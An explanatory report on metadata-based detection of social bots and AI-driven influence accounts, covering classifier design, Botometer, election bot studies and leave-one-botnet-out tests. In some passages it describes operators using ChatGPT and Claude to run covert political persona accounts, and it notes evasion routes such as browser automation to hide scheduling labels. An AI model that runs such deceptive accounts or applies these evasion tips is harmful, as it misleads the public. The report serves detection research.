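# Detecting AI-driven political accounts from account metadata: what earlier bot research can and cannot show

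## Bots, account metadata and how classifiers use it

A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. The software usually posts, replies, likes and follows through a platform's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs read and write data. Twitter, founded in 2006 and renamed X in 2023, kept its API open for years and encouraged developers to automate accounts. Nearly all early research on bots is about Twitter. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces one of the first political uses of bots to the 2010 special Senate election in Massachusetts, where a small network of automated accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate.

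The same API let researchers download account records, which they began to search for signs that separate bots from people. Many of those signs are in account metadata rather than the wording of posts. They include an account's age, its posting rate, the number of accounts it follows and the program that sends its posts. Large language models have since begun to write posts for influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In at least one documented case, a model also chose what the accounts did. Whether the older metadata patterns still expose such accounts depends partly on what those patterns measured.

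### Automated, deceptive, coordinated, AI-written

Each of these four properties sometimes occurs without the others, but people often treat them as one because a single covert campaign can have all four.

- **Automated.** A news outlet's feed tweets headlines on a schedule, with an editor looking in now and then. Software runs it, and it deceives nobody.
- **Deceptive.** A paid troll at the Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of such workers, typed pro-Russian posts by hand under an invented name.
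- **Coordinated.** During Ethiopia's civil war of 2020–2022 the government and its supporters, some of them living abroad, pushed shared messages on Twitter, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, recount. A supporter who joined in by hand, under a real name and out of conviction, was coordinated and neither automated nor deceptive.
- **AI-written.** A town councillor asks a language model to tidy up a post, then pastes it into an ordinary account.

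Metadata is better evidence for some properties of an account than for others. A high posting rate is decent evidence that an account is automated, but it doesn't show who is paying for it. It also cannot distinguish a news feed from a propaganda feed that runs on the same scheduling program.

The word "bot" has no settled meaning. Twitter's *Bot or not*, a company post from 2020, defined a bot as "an automated account — nothing more or less". Ferrara, in *Bots, elections, and social media*, requires that software rather than a person "predominantly" control the account, and notes that this definition does not specify intent. Other researchers also count accounts that software only partly controls. If a politician's staff schedule a third of the posts on an account, it is a bot under this looser definition but not under Ferrara's. According to a review by the Social Science Research Council,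 an American research organisation, these differences make findings from different projects hard to compare. The looser definition is more useful for studying influence operations, because many of their accounts mix software with human work.

Researchers call accounts that mix automation with human control cyborgs. Nobody has defined how much automation makes a person's account a cyborg, or how much human attention makes a bot one. Gorwa and Guilbeault reported in 2018 that any human involvement was enough to disrupt the detection programs of the time that relied on account features.

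### What account metadata contains

Outside researchers and the platform itself have very different records to work with.

| Kind of record | Examples | Who could see it on Twitter before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile fields | creation date, screen name, description, default picture, verified mark | anyone using the API |
| Counts | posts, followers, accounts followed, likes given | anyone using the API |
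| Timing | the time of each post, gaps between posts | anyone using the API |
| Posting software | official phone app, scheduling service, custom script | anyone using the API |
| Follow links | which accounts follow which | anyone using the API, but slowly |
| Connection and device data | network (IP) addresses, sign-in emails, phone numbers, browser signatures | the platform |
| Payments | who bought an advertisement, and with what | the platform |

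A platform can use its private records to link accounts that look unrelated from outside, for example because the same browser signs in to all of them. According to Oneindia, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said in May 2022 that the company's reviewers used both public and private data, including IP addresses, phone numbers and browser signatures, to judge whether an account was spam. Private data also has limits, since a careful operator can disguise an IP address.

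Researchers define metadata differently. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) classes posting times, hashtags and links as content. A wider definition of metadata covers every recorded fact about an account and its posts except the wording, so it includes posting times.

The earliest detection rules used raw metadata, treating an account as suspicious if it was new or followed far more people than followed it back. Later work computes new quantities from the raw fields. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, divided each count by the account's age in hours. An account 100 days (2,400 hours) old with 12,000 posts, for example, averages five posts an hour. They also measured how random a screen name looks. They calculated the frequency of each of the 3,969 possible pairs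 of adjacent characters in more than two million names, then scored each name by the geometric mean of its pairs' frequencies. Script-generated strings of letters and digits tend to contain rare pairs, so they score low.

The classifier does not use account age as a feature by itself because doing so made it less accurate. Account age reflected when each dataset was collected more than how bots behave. In 2019 Twitter also stopped supplying a field that had helped to identify bots, which recorded whether a user had switched on location sharing. Any method that relies on metadata depends on what the platform chooses to publish.

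### Building and scoring a classifier

A bot classifier is a program that learns from labelled accounts to score new ones as bot or human. Researchers have obtained labelled accounts by asking students to judge profiles, buying fake followers from vendors, setting up "honeypot" accounts to attract spammers, and copying lists of bots whose owners openly declare them.

Almost none of these methods establishes who or what runs an account. In one widely used hand-labelled dataset, the annotators agreed on 75% of accounts, while two people labelling at random would agree on about half. Labels can also come from metadata. Yang and colleagues labelled bots in a dataset on the 2018 American midterm elections by looking for suspicious correlations in when accounts were created and when they tweeted. Twitter later suspended most of these accounts, which supports the labels. But if a later study finds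 that timing separates bots from humans in that dataset, the result partly reflects the rule used to label them.

Next the researchers turn each account into a row of numbers, called features, and train a model on the rows. Many use a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account posts more than five times an hour and, if so, whether it has fewer than 50 followers. Training picks the questions and cut-off values that best separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, so the trees differ, and each tree's classification of a new account counts as one vote.

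The account's bot score is the share of trees that vote "bot". An account with a score of 0.7 resembles the training bots more than an account with a score of 0.3 does, but the score does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot. The actual chance also depends on the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts examined. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) reports that users of one public tool very commonly misread the score as a probability.

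Researchers must choose a threshold to turn bot scores into yes-or-no labels. In a study of the 2016 American presidential election, Ferrara and a co-author scored the 50,000 most active accounts in their data and used a threshold of 0.5. They counted 7,183 accounts as likely bots and left 2,654 undecided because their scores were too close to the threshold. A different threshold would have given a different number of bots. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare the full distribution of scores between groups of accounts where possible, and to repeat the analysis at several thresholds when they need yes-or-no labels.

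The last step is to test the classifier. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the labelled accounts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The results apply outside the study only if the bots there resemble those in the training data, an assumption that matters greatly for AI-driven accounts.

Several measures summarise a test. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots:

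| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Humans | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of real bots that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of humans that it wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots: 80 of 170, or 47%.
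- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

Accuracy would be 89% in this example. A program that never flagged any account would reach 90%, because 90% of the accounts are human, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level of chance. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, is the figure that matters to somebody accused of being a bot. In this example, more than half of the flagged accounts belong to people.

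Many papers also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold, it doesn't show how many people a classifier would wrongly flag in practice.

Authors do not always use these terms consistently. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes a threshold above which 10% of accounts are human and calls this "a false positive rate of 10%". By the definitions above, this is a precision of 90%. The false positive rate could be far lower or higher, depending on how many humans were in the sample.

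### Botometer

Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, is the best-known public bot detector. Researchers at Indiana University built it, and it let anyone with a Twitter account check another account for free. By 2022 it was handling about 250,000 queries a day, and many political studies used its scores to identify bots.

Botometer uses tweet content and other data as well as account metadata. It downloads an account's 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention the account, and computes more than 1,000 features in six classes: user profile, friends, network, timing, content and language, and sentiment. The language features count things like verbs and adjectives and work only for English, so the tool also returns a score that omits them. Version 4 added separate random forests for different kinds of bot. That version reached an AUC of 0.99 on its own labelled datasets.

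The most informative features vary with the kind of bot. For fake followers, which vendors sell to inflate somebody's popularity, the most informative feature in one dataset was the ratio of accounts followed to followers, which is metadata. "Social spambots" imitate ordinary users and often support or attack political candidates. Yang and colleagues report in their review of Botometer that the top feature for these bots was how much the emotional intensity of their tweets varied, followed by an average friend count. A study that finds political bots with Botometer is therefore weak evidence that metadata exposed them.

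Some classifiers come closer to using metadata alone. When Twitter's download limits made Botometer too slow for the 2017 French presidential election, Ferrara trained a classifier on the same data as Botometer, using only user metadata and activity features, and reported an accuracy and an AUC both above 80%. BotometerLite, the classifier built on the posting rates and screen-name measures described earlier, uses only the profile record that Twitter attached to every tweet. Researchers could check up to 8.6 million accounts a day with it, against 43,200 with the full tool, but it is somewhat less accurate. It also examines accounts one at a time, so it cannot detect accounts acting together. Coordination detection compares accounts with each other and looks for groups whose actions are too alike to be independent.

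In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which shut down the live version of Botometer. Its successor, Botometer X, serves stored scores based on data from before June 2023. BotometerLite produced those scores, according to the documentation for the *botometer* software from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). According to the university's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry, users can also have new scores calculated if they bring their own data. The stored data ends about half a year after ChatGPT's release, so accounts created later have no stored scores.

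### AI-written text and AI-chosen behaviour

An influence operation can use a language model as a writer or as something closer to an account manager. OpenAI disclosed an operation in the Philippines that used ChatGPT as a writer. The operators had it analyse posts about President Bongbong Marcos and suggest themes for replies, then asked it for large batches of comments, typically of no more than ten words. OpenAI does not report that the model chose when an account would post or whom it would follow.

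Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries, each account with its own political persona. The operator used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write replies and to select whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their content went viral.

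A language model can run a social media account through a simple loop. *AI-Gram* (2026) presents an experimental social network on which every account is openly an AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses actions as well as words. At each turn, the software gives the model its persona and recent posts from accounts it follows. The model chooses one action from a fixed list: post, comment, reply with an image, like, follow or wait. The software carries out the action, and the loop repeats.

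Between a writing aid and a self-directing network there are intermediate stages. Schroeder and colleagues arrange them on a ladder of four levels:

1. People use a model to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Many accounts keep up distinct synthetic personas, with people still largely in charge.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

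They warn against confusing coordination with autonomy, since accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule are coordinated but not autonomous. In October 2026 they found no clear evidence that fully autonomous "swarms" were running influence operations at scale, and they expected mixed teams of people and models to come first. The operation Anthropic uncovered already shows part of the third level, because the model chose engagements for accounts whose political aims a human operator had set.

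The effect of AI on an account's metadata depends heavily on whether a model only writes the posts or also chooses the account's actions. If an operator keeps an old posting script and only replaces its stock phrases with generated text, the posting times, follower counts and posting software stay the same, so a classifier that uses only metadata performs exactly as before. A tool like Botometer, which also analyzes the text, may lose some of the signals it uses. When a model chooses the actions, its choices shape part of the metadata. For example, waiting lengthens the gap between posts, and following another account changes the follower-to-following ratio. The resulting pattern might look more human than a script's, or it might have regularities that no older dataset contains.

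Some researchers already expect metadata to become less useful for detecting bots. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* warns that language models let bots produce human-like metadata as well as text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) focuses on the wording of posts, which it suggests may hold stronger clues. But an agent that chooses among likes, comments and follows does not control all the data recorded about an account. The operator still has to create or buy the accounts, connect to the platform from a network address, and pay for computing, and most traces of that work are in records that only companies hold.

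## Comparisons of accounts labelled as bot or human

A metadata signature is a pattern in account metadata that is more common among bots than among humans in some dataset. To look for one, researchers can label a sample of accounts as bot or human and compare the two groups. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017) compared the groups on eleven quantities, including retweets, links and posting software. They said their results were "paving the way" for reliable classification of "automated political infiltration" and advertising campaigns. However, they did not select the accounts for any link to politics.

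### How the accounts were chosen and labelled

The team recorded Twitter's live stream for 30 days in April 2016 and collected about 65 million tweets from 2.9 million accounts. At first they believed they had captured every tweet from the period. A longer journal version, *A Large-scale Behavioural Analysis of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2019), states that the stream carried only 1% of tweets, so their activity counts are lower bounds.

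A 1% sample of tweets also over-represents busy accounts. If every tweet has a 1% chance of being sampled, an account that posts ten times a month has about a 10% chance of appearing in the data, while one that posts 500 times is almost certain to appear. The humans in the study were therefore probably more active than typical users.

The researchers then picked accounts from four popularity bands: more than 9 million followers, about 1 million, about 100,000 and about 1,000. They left out accounts between the bands and those with fewer than 900 followers. The vast majority of bots have fewer than a thousand followers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Celebrity Twitter accounts display bot-like behaviour*, a news item about the research. Most bots are therefore below the 900-follower cutoff or close to it.

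Four undergraduates spent a month labelling the accounts. A program showed them each profile with a summary of its metadata, and they also looked at the account's page and the links it posted. All four judged every account, then settled disagreements by discussion. They discarded inactive and suspended accounts, which left 1,525 bots and 2,010 humans. Depending on the band, all four agreed on between 81% and 96% of accounts.

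The team had first tried BotOrNot, as Botometer was then called. It agreed with the students' labels on only 43% to 59% of accounts, depending on the band. In the 2019 version, Gilani and colleagues report that BotOrNot flagged 707 of the 1,525 accounts labelled as bots, a recall of 46%, and 943 of the 2,010 labelled as human, a false positive rate of 47%. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.50, the same as chance.

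Gilani and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the tool's training data, which contained rather different bots. Errors in the students' labels or a different idea of what counts as a bot could also explain it. Nobody had independent knowledge of who or what ran the accounts, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right. As the researchers acknowledge, students would have labelled a perfectly disguised bot as human. The human group therefore includes any covert account that fooled them.

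Other researchers have since used this dataset to test classifiers on bots that were not in their training data. The study of fox8, a botnet that posted text from ChatGPT, also took some of its human accounts from the dataset.

### What the bots did differently

Bots posted an average of 303 statuses (original tweets or retweets) in the month, and humans posted 192. These averages do not match the totals in either version. Dividing statuses by accounts gives 92 for bots and 65 for humans in the 2017 version, and 255 and 166 in the 2019 version. Bots posted between 40% and 60% more than humans in all three comparisons, so the direction of the difference looks reliable even though the exact figures do not. In the 2017 data, about 50 celebrity-level accounts produced 55% of all statuses, so the overall average is a poor guide to how much an ordinary account posts.

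**Retweets.** Outside the celebrity band, bots made 2.2 times as many retweets as humans. Bots wrote 13 original tweets for every retweet and humans wrote 18, so retweets made up only about 7% of bots' statuses and 5% of humans'.

**Links.** Bots posted more links to outside websites in every band. The reported gap was smallest among celebrity accounts and largest in the 1,000-follower band, where bots posted 485% more. The gap is much smaller in the 2019 version's totals, where bots posted 55% of all links and 54% of all statuses, or 0.42 links per status compared with 0.39 for humans. These totals are hard to reconcile with such large gaps within the bands. Going by the totals, bots posted more links mainly because they posted more of everything.

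Human tweets received 27 times as many likes as bot tweets in the celebrity band, three times as many in the 1-million-follower band and twice as many in the 100,000-follower band. In the 1,000-follower band, bot tweets received 1.5 times as many likes as human tweets. The students thought that many of these small accounts belonged to networks of bots that promoted one another. Humans also gave more likes, averaging 8,251 over the life of an account, compared with 5,445 for bots.

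**Posting software.** Of the human accounts, 91.77% posted only through Twitter's website or mobile apps. A few, especially celebrities, also used dashboards and scheduling services. Bots used a wider range of programs, from professional publishing tools such as SocialFlow and Hootsuite to simple services such as IFTTT, which can post a tweet when something happens on another platform. Bots also often posted through the website and mobile apps, probably because people sometimes ran those accounts by hand. Scheduling software is fairly good evidence of automation, but posts from an ordinary app are weak evidence that a person runs the account.

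### Signs that change with popularity

The summary table in the 2017 version shows whether bots or humans had the higher value in each band. The last column gives the confidence level at which a statistical test found a difference between the two groups across all four bands together.

| Quantity | Over 9 million followers | About 1 million | About 100,000 | About 1,000 | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
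| Account age | bots | similar | similar | similar | no mark |
| Original tweets | similar | bots | bots | bots | no mark |
| Retweets made | humans | bots | bots | bots | 99% |
| Replies and mentions | similar | bots | bots | bots | 99% |
| Links posted | bots | bots | bots | bots | 99% |
| Data uploaded (such as images) | bots | bots | bots | bots | 95% |
| Likes received per tweet | humans | humans | humans | bots | 99% |
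| Retweets received per tweet | humans | humans | humans | bots | 99% |
| Likes given | bots | humans | humans | humans | 99% |
| Followers per account followed | bots | bots | bots | bots | no mark |
| Number of posting programs | bots | bots | bots | bots | 99% |

Four of the eleven signs reverse between follower bands. Frequent retweeting, for example, points to a bot among accounts with 1,000 followers but to a human among celebrities. A single cut-off for retweets would therefore misclassify accounts in one group or the other. Gilani and colleagues (2019) suggest that researchers could build a separate classifier for each band.

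The study marks no significant difference between bots and humans in tweet volume, account age or follower ratio. It used a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with how widely individual accounts vary. A few accounts that post thousands of times a month can hide a real gap among the rest, so the missing mark does not prove that bots and humans behave alike. But the study offers little support for treating high tweet volume as a general sign of a bot, although it is probably the best-known sign.

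The follower ratio also does not fit the old rule that bots follow many accounts and attract few followers. In the 1,000-follower band, bots had about 30 followers for every account they followed, while humans had about two. An account with 1,000 followers would follow about 33 others at the bots' ratio and 500 at the humans'. The old rule describes spam accounts trying to attract followers, but many of the bots in this study were broadcasting to an audience they already had.

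### Political purpose, news outlets and circular labels

Gilani and colleagues did not sort the 1,525 bots by purpose, such as politics or advertising, and listed this as future work. The study therefore cannot show that any sign is more common among political bots than among other bots. The abstract of the 2019 version omits the claim about political infiltration, and that version reports that bots linked most often to a website that sold custom T-shirts.

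The students excluded every suspended account, which may have made political infiltration even rarer in their sample, because Twitter suspends accounts partly for deception. The remaining bots were ones Twitter had approved of or failed to catch.

The study's definition of a bot is also very broad, covering any account that "consistently involves automation", even if people do some of the work. The accounts of CNN, Fox News, MTV and the character Captain America all count as bots. So does ActualidadRT, the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster RT, which is political but posts under its own name. A classifier trained to recognise these accounts learns to detect scheduled publishing.

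Part of the result is circular, because the students saw much of the metadata that the researchers later compared. Before labelling an account, they saw its age, average tweet frequency, replies, likes received, follower ratio and posting software, which correspond to six of the eleven quantities in the table.

The circularity affects some signs more than others. The students were shown age, tweet volume and follower ratio, yet none of these is marked as significant. Posting software is more of a concern because the students considered the number and type of programs when choosing labels. The same problem affects a classifier the team later trained on these labels. The University of Cambridge reports that it was about 86% accurate with 21 features, but this figure measures how well it reproduced the students' judgements. Its accuracy in identifying automation could be higher or lower.

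### Why bots retweeted and linked

Gilani and colleagues think that bots relied on retweets and links because of "their difficulty in creating novel material". Gilani told the university that bots "aren't that good at creating original Twitter content" and that conversations with them were mostly gibberish. This was a reasonable description of most bots in 2016. Their operators could fill an account with other people's posts, headlines from a news feed or prewritten sentences, but could not easily produce thousands of new, sensible messages.

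Language models remove that difficulty. The operators in the Philippines who used ChatGPT to write batches of short political comments did not need to borrow material. If Gilani and colleagues are right about why bots retweeted, heavy retweeting should become a weaker sign of a bot as operators adopt these models, even when the rest of an account's software stays the same. Changing how an account's text is written can therefore alter its metadata indirectly.

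The researchers did not test their explanation, and some of their own results fit it poorly. Retweets were only about 7% of bots' statuses, and they noticed a "non-negligible" number of bots that created original content. Many bots also had reasons to retweet or link that were unrelated to a shortage of material. A news outlet links to its articles to attract readers, and a T-shirt seller links to products to attract customers. An operator who is paid to make a politician look popular may retweet that politician whether or not a model could write something new.

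How language models affect these signs should therefore depend on what an account is for. An account that retweets to look busy can switch to generated posts, but one that exists to spread a particular link or inflate somebody's retweet count will probably keep doing so, and that behaviour will remain visible in its metadata.

A scheduling service leaves its label on each post regardless of how original the text is, so generating the text with a language model does not remove the label. An operator can avoid the label by automating an ordinary web browser, which makes posts appear to come from Twitter's website and does not require a language model.

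### Bots in Russian political discussion

Some of these signs also appear in research on politics. In *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2017) studied discussion of Russian politics between February 2014 and December 2015. They trained several classifiers, combined their results, and found that the software used for tweeting was among the best predictors of whether an account was a bot.

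New York University's *How do you spot a Russian bot?* (2017) covers about 15 million tweets from 230,000 accounts. Of the 93,000 accounts active in both of the study's collection periods, the classifiers labelled nearly 63,000, or 67%, as bots. On most days, bots produced more than half of the tweets from accounts that actively discussed Russian politics.

The work relied heavily on human judgement. More than 50 Russian undergraduates spent 15 weeks analysing political posts, according to Washington Square News' *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018). Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2019) inferred the accounts' nationality from metadata, counting an account as Russian if it used Twitter's Russian-language interface for at least 75% of the political tweets they had collected from it. An operator in any country can choose that setting.

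The Russian results support three of the familiar signs. Humans posted more often from mobile devices and bots more often from the web, human tweets more often included a location, and bots retweeted more. Stukal told the university that the two groups were otherwise "not dramatically different" in how they tweeted, which he took as evidence that the bots were fairly sophisticated.

Several details differ from the results of Gilani and colleagues:

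- **Software.** Posting from the web pointed towards a bot in the Russian data. Gilani and colleagues grouped the website with mobile apps as the software that humans typically used.
- **Links.** The most common kind of Russian bot tweeted news headlines without linking to the stories. A classifier that expected bots to post many links could have missed these accounts.
- **Volume.** Most of the Russian bots did not tweet much more often than humans, at least about politics. The researchers had collected only political tweets, so they could not tell how often the accounts posted about anything else.

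Posting software helped distinguish bots from humans in both studies, but the programs associated with bots differed between them. Researchers would have to retrain a classifier for each country and period, and whenever operators changed their tools.

In their Russian study, Stukal and colleagues also went further than Gilani and colleagues in asking what the bots were for. They suggest that many were meant to raise news stories, and the outlets that published them, in search engine rankings, which might explain why so many posted headlines without links. The evidence is only suggestive, since the team inferred this purpose from what the bots posted and had no access to the operators.

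Many bots spread pro-government messages, but others seem to have promoted opposition activities or mocked the government, so automation alone did not identify an account's side. The findings did not suggest that bots were mainly a tool of the Russian state, which also had people posting by hand. According to a review of earlier research in *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*, state-sponsored troll accounts can differ from random accounts in the programs they use to post to Twitter. Unusual software may therefore be a sign of either a bot or an organised office of human workers, and a classifier trained only on the labels "bot" and "human" has no category for such an office.

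### The signals used in American and French election studies

Studies of Western elections used a similar list of signs. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, describe the strongest signals for separating bots from humans as follows:

- a default profile, since customising one takes human effort;
- no location data, since people often post from phones that record where they are;
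- a large number of tweets and frequent posting;
- a high proportion of retweets;
- few followers compared with the number of accounts followed;
- a recently created account;
- a random-looking username.

The list of signals came from earlier analysis of BotOrNot, not from a comparison of accounts in the election discussion. The researchers used BotOrNot to label those accounts and estimated that about 400,000, or 15% of those taking part, were bots. Because BotOrNot used these signals to label the accounts, the election data cannot independently confirm that political bots have them.

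Later papers gave the list a more political meaning. *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017) cites the American study as showing that much the same signals separate humans from "in particular, political bots", although the American paper presented them as signals of bots in general. *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation* (Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman, 2018) repeats the list almost word for word in a study of accounts that retweeted Russian trolls. All three papers draw on the same research into general bots, so they do not independently confirm a political signature.

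Badawy and colleagues took their troll accounts from a list of 2,752 identified in an official investigation and released by the US Congress, rather than finding them through metadata. They used Botometer only to estimate how many of the accounts that retweeted the trolls were bots. It classified 4.9% of the liberal users and 6.2% of the conservative users as bots.

In the American study, Bessi and Ferrara also argue that bots kept pushing their message whatever was happening, while humans reacted to events such as the presidential debates. Their hourly figures only partly support this, because tweets from accounts labelled as bots also surged around debates, from 1,000–2,000 an hour in an ordinary week to about 10,000. Tweets from accounts labelled as human rose from 5,000–10,000 an hour to peaks of 60,000–80,000.

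The French study is a clearer test of metadata because its classifier used no text. Ferrara examined the spread of "MacronLeaks", documents taken from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and published two days before the vote in May 2017. The classifier used ten facts about each account. Five were counts of tweets, followers, accounts followed, likes given and appearances on other users' lists. The other five were yes-or-no fields, such as whether the account had a default profile, shared its location or carried Twitter's verified mark.

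None of the classifier's training data came from the French election. The classifier was 92% accurate in cross-validation, and it classified 18,324 (about 18%) of the 99,378 accounts that posted about MacronLeaks as bots.

These bots were less active than the humans. They posted an average of 2.86 tweets about MacronLeaks, compared with 3.81 for humans, which is the opposite of what the list of signals would suggest. They had also given an average of 228 likes, compared with 13,774 for humans. Ferrara suggests that the operators kept activity low to avoid detection.

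Classification errors could produce the same pattern. A real person who has just joined Twitter also has few followers, few likes and a default profile, so the classifier may have labelled some newcomers as bots. Ferrara checked the 15 most active accounts that the classifier had flagged and found that 13 had since been deleted, suspended or restricted. But the flagged accounts averaged fewer than three campaign tweets each, so the 15 most active are weak evidence about the other 18,309. Twitter can also suspend an account for what it shares, so a suspension does not prove that software ran the account.

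The two research groups also disagreed about what counted as a bot. Ferrara treated Twitter's verified mark as conclusive proof that an account was human, whereas Gilani and colleagues labelled CNN and other major news outlets as bots. Gilani and colleagues also found that bots had more followers per account followed than humans did, but the averages in the French data give a lower ratio for bots (about 1.3) than for humans (about 1.8). Some of the disagreement over metadata signatures therefore comes from how accounts were labelled, and would exist even if bots never changed their behaviour.

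Some accounts in the French data appeared in early November 2016, supported Donald Trump for about a week around the American election, then went silent until they joined the MacronLeaks campaign in May. This pattern has more to do with deception than with automation, and Ferrara suspects a black market in reusable political bots. A real supporter who cared only about elections could leave a similar record, so the pattern is weak evidence against any single account. It is more suspicious when many accounts share the same dates. Language models do not remove this clue, because better text cannot change an account's creation date or fill a past gap in its activity.

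## Tests on bots a classifier was not trained on

An influence operation usually runs accounts that nobody has labelled yet. Cross-validation cannot show how well a classifier would catch them, because it draws the test accounts from the same datasets as the training accounts. Between 2017 and 2023, several research groups tested classifiers on unfamiliar bots. Performance usually fell sharply, even though these bots dated from before operators could easily use large language models.

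### Campaign bots that passed as human

In the 2014 mayoral election in Rome, one of the runners-up hired a marketing firm that publicised his policies with almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes the accounts as having stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, most of whom were real users. Each account posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, all the accounts retweeted him within minutes.

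These accounts had few of the signs that election researchers looked for, such as default profiles, low follower counts and constant posting. The team also studied 3,457 accounts that promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and 464 that advertised products on Amazon. Both groups hid their advertising among harmless posts.

Cresci and colleagues labelled the accounts by comparing them with one another. They classed 991 accounts as bots, about half of those that had retweeted the candidate. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) reports that two annotators agreed closely on the political accounts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.35 for the Amazon accounts, so those labels are less certain.

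The researchers then asked 247 paid participants from 42 countries to classify a mixture of accounts. Three people judged each account and the majority decided. The participants recognised 91% of older, cruder spambots and 92% of humans, but only 24% of the bots from the three newer groups. They caught only 8% of the political retweeters. The researchers had admitted only people who could already tell crude spambots from humans, which partly explains the 91% and 92% figures.

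Twitter did little better with the newer bots. Several years after they appeared, it had suspended about 5% of the political retweeters, 4% of the app advertisers and none of the Amazon advertisers. But it had suspended 73% of a set of purchased fake followers and 99% of a group that sent people links to scams. Twitter may have noticed some of the newer bots and chosen not to suspend them, so these figures show only what it removed.

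BotOrNot caught 95% of the Amazon advertisers but only 21% of the political retweeters. It wrongly flagged 2% of the humans in the first test and 8% in the second. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.97 for the advertisers and 0.56 for the retweeters. An average over both groups would have hidden how poorly it detected the political bots.

The operators of the Rome accounts made them look human by copying text from songs and famous people, so the accounts did not need to generate their own. One visible weakness was that the accounts never replied to the dozens of people who tried to talk to them, according to Cresci and colleagues. A language model could now write those replies, but it would not hide the simultaneous retweets.

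### Leaving one botnet out

In *LOBO* (short for "leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard way to test classifiers on unfamiliar bots. They collected more than 1.5 million bots in about 20 classes, mostly from earlier research. Some classes were single botnets, including one of 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. Others were collections from one source, such as bots caught by honeypots or the accounts that Gilani and colleagues' students had labelled.

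The researchers built the human group by starting from a real user and repeatedly adding the accounts that people in the group followed. They assumed that real people rarely follow bots. But the Rome accounts had thousands of genuine followers, so the human group may include some well-disguised bots.

The classifier used 30 features, most of them metadata, such as follower count, likes given, how long the account had been active and how many programs it used to post. A few came from the text, including average tweet length and how much an account's tweets differed from one another.

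In an ordinary test on 105,000 bots and 105,000 humans, with 70% of the accounts for training and 30% for testing, the best version was 97.8% accurate. The leave-one-botnet-out test uses the same data differently:

1. Choose one class of bots as the target, for example the political retweeters.
2. Remove every account in that class from the training data.
3. Train the classifier on all the other bots and on humans.
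4. Run it on the target class and count how many accounts it flags.
5. Put the class back and repeat the procedure with the next one.

Every account in the target class is a bot, so the "accuracy" that Echeverría and colleagues report for it is recall, which averaged 54.9%. Some classes were thousands of times larger than others, which might have distorted the result, so they also ran a balanced test 100 times with 500 accounts from each class. Average recall was then 57.5%.

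The paper contains two slips that affect how to read the results. In the text, class E is the app advertisers and class F is the political retweeters, but F has 3,320 accounts and Cresci and colleagues identified only 991 political retweeters. F must therefore be the app advertisers, and E, with 551 accounts, the retweeters. The column headings in the first test's results table also seem to be shifted by one. The column headed as recall on unseen bots averages 86%, while the one headed as the gain from training on them averages 58%, much closer to the 54.9% in the text.

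The table below gives results for eight classes, with the names corrected. The first column of figures comes from the balanced test. The other two come from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers added a few bots from the target class to the training data.

| Target class | Recall when unseen | After 32 examples | After 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bursty" bots, which tweeted links right after creation and then went silent | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
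| Bots caught by honeypots | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Bots with about 100,000 followers, labelled by students | 66% | 74% | 95% |
| Star Wars quotation bots | 62% | over 99% | 100% |
| Political retweeters from Rome | 49% | 89% | 96% |
| Spammers of scam links | 2% | 49% | 82% |
| Spammers of job offers | 2% | 97% | over 99% |
| App advertisers | under 1% | 95% | 98% |

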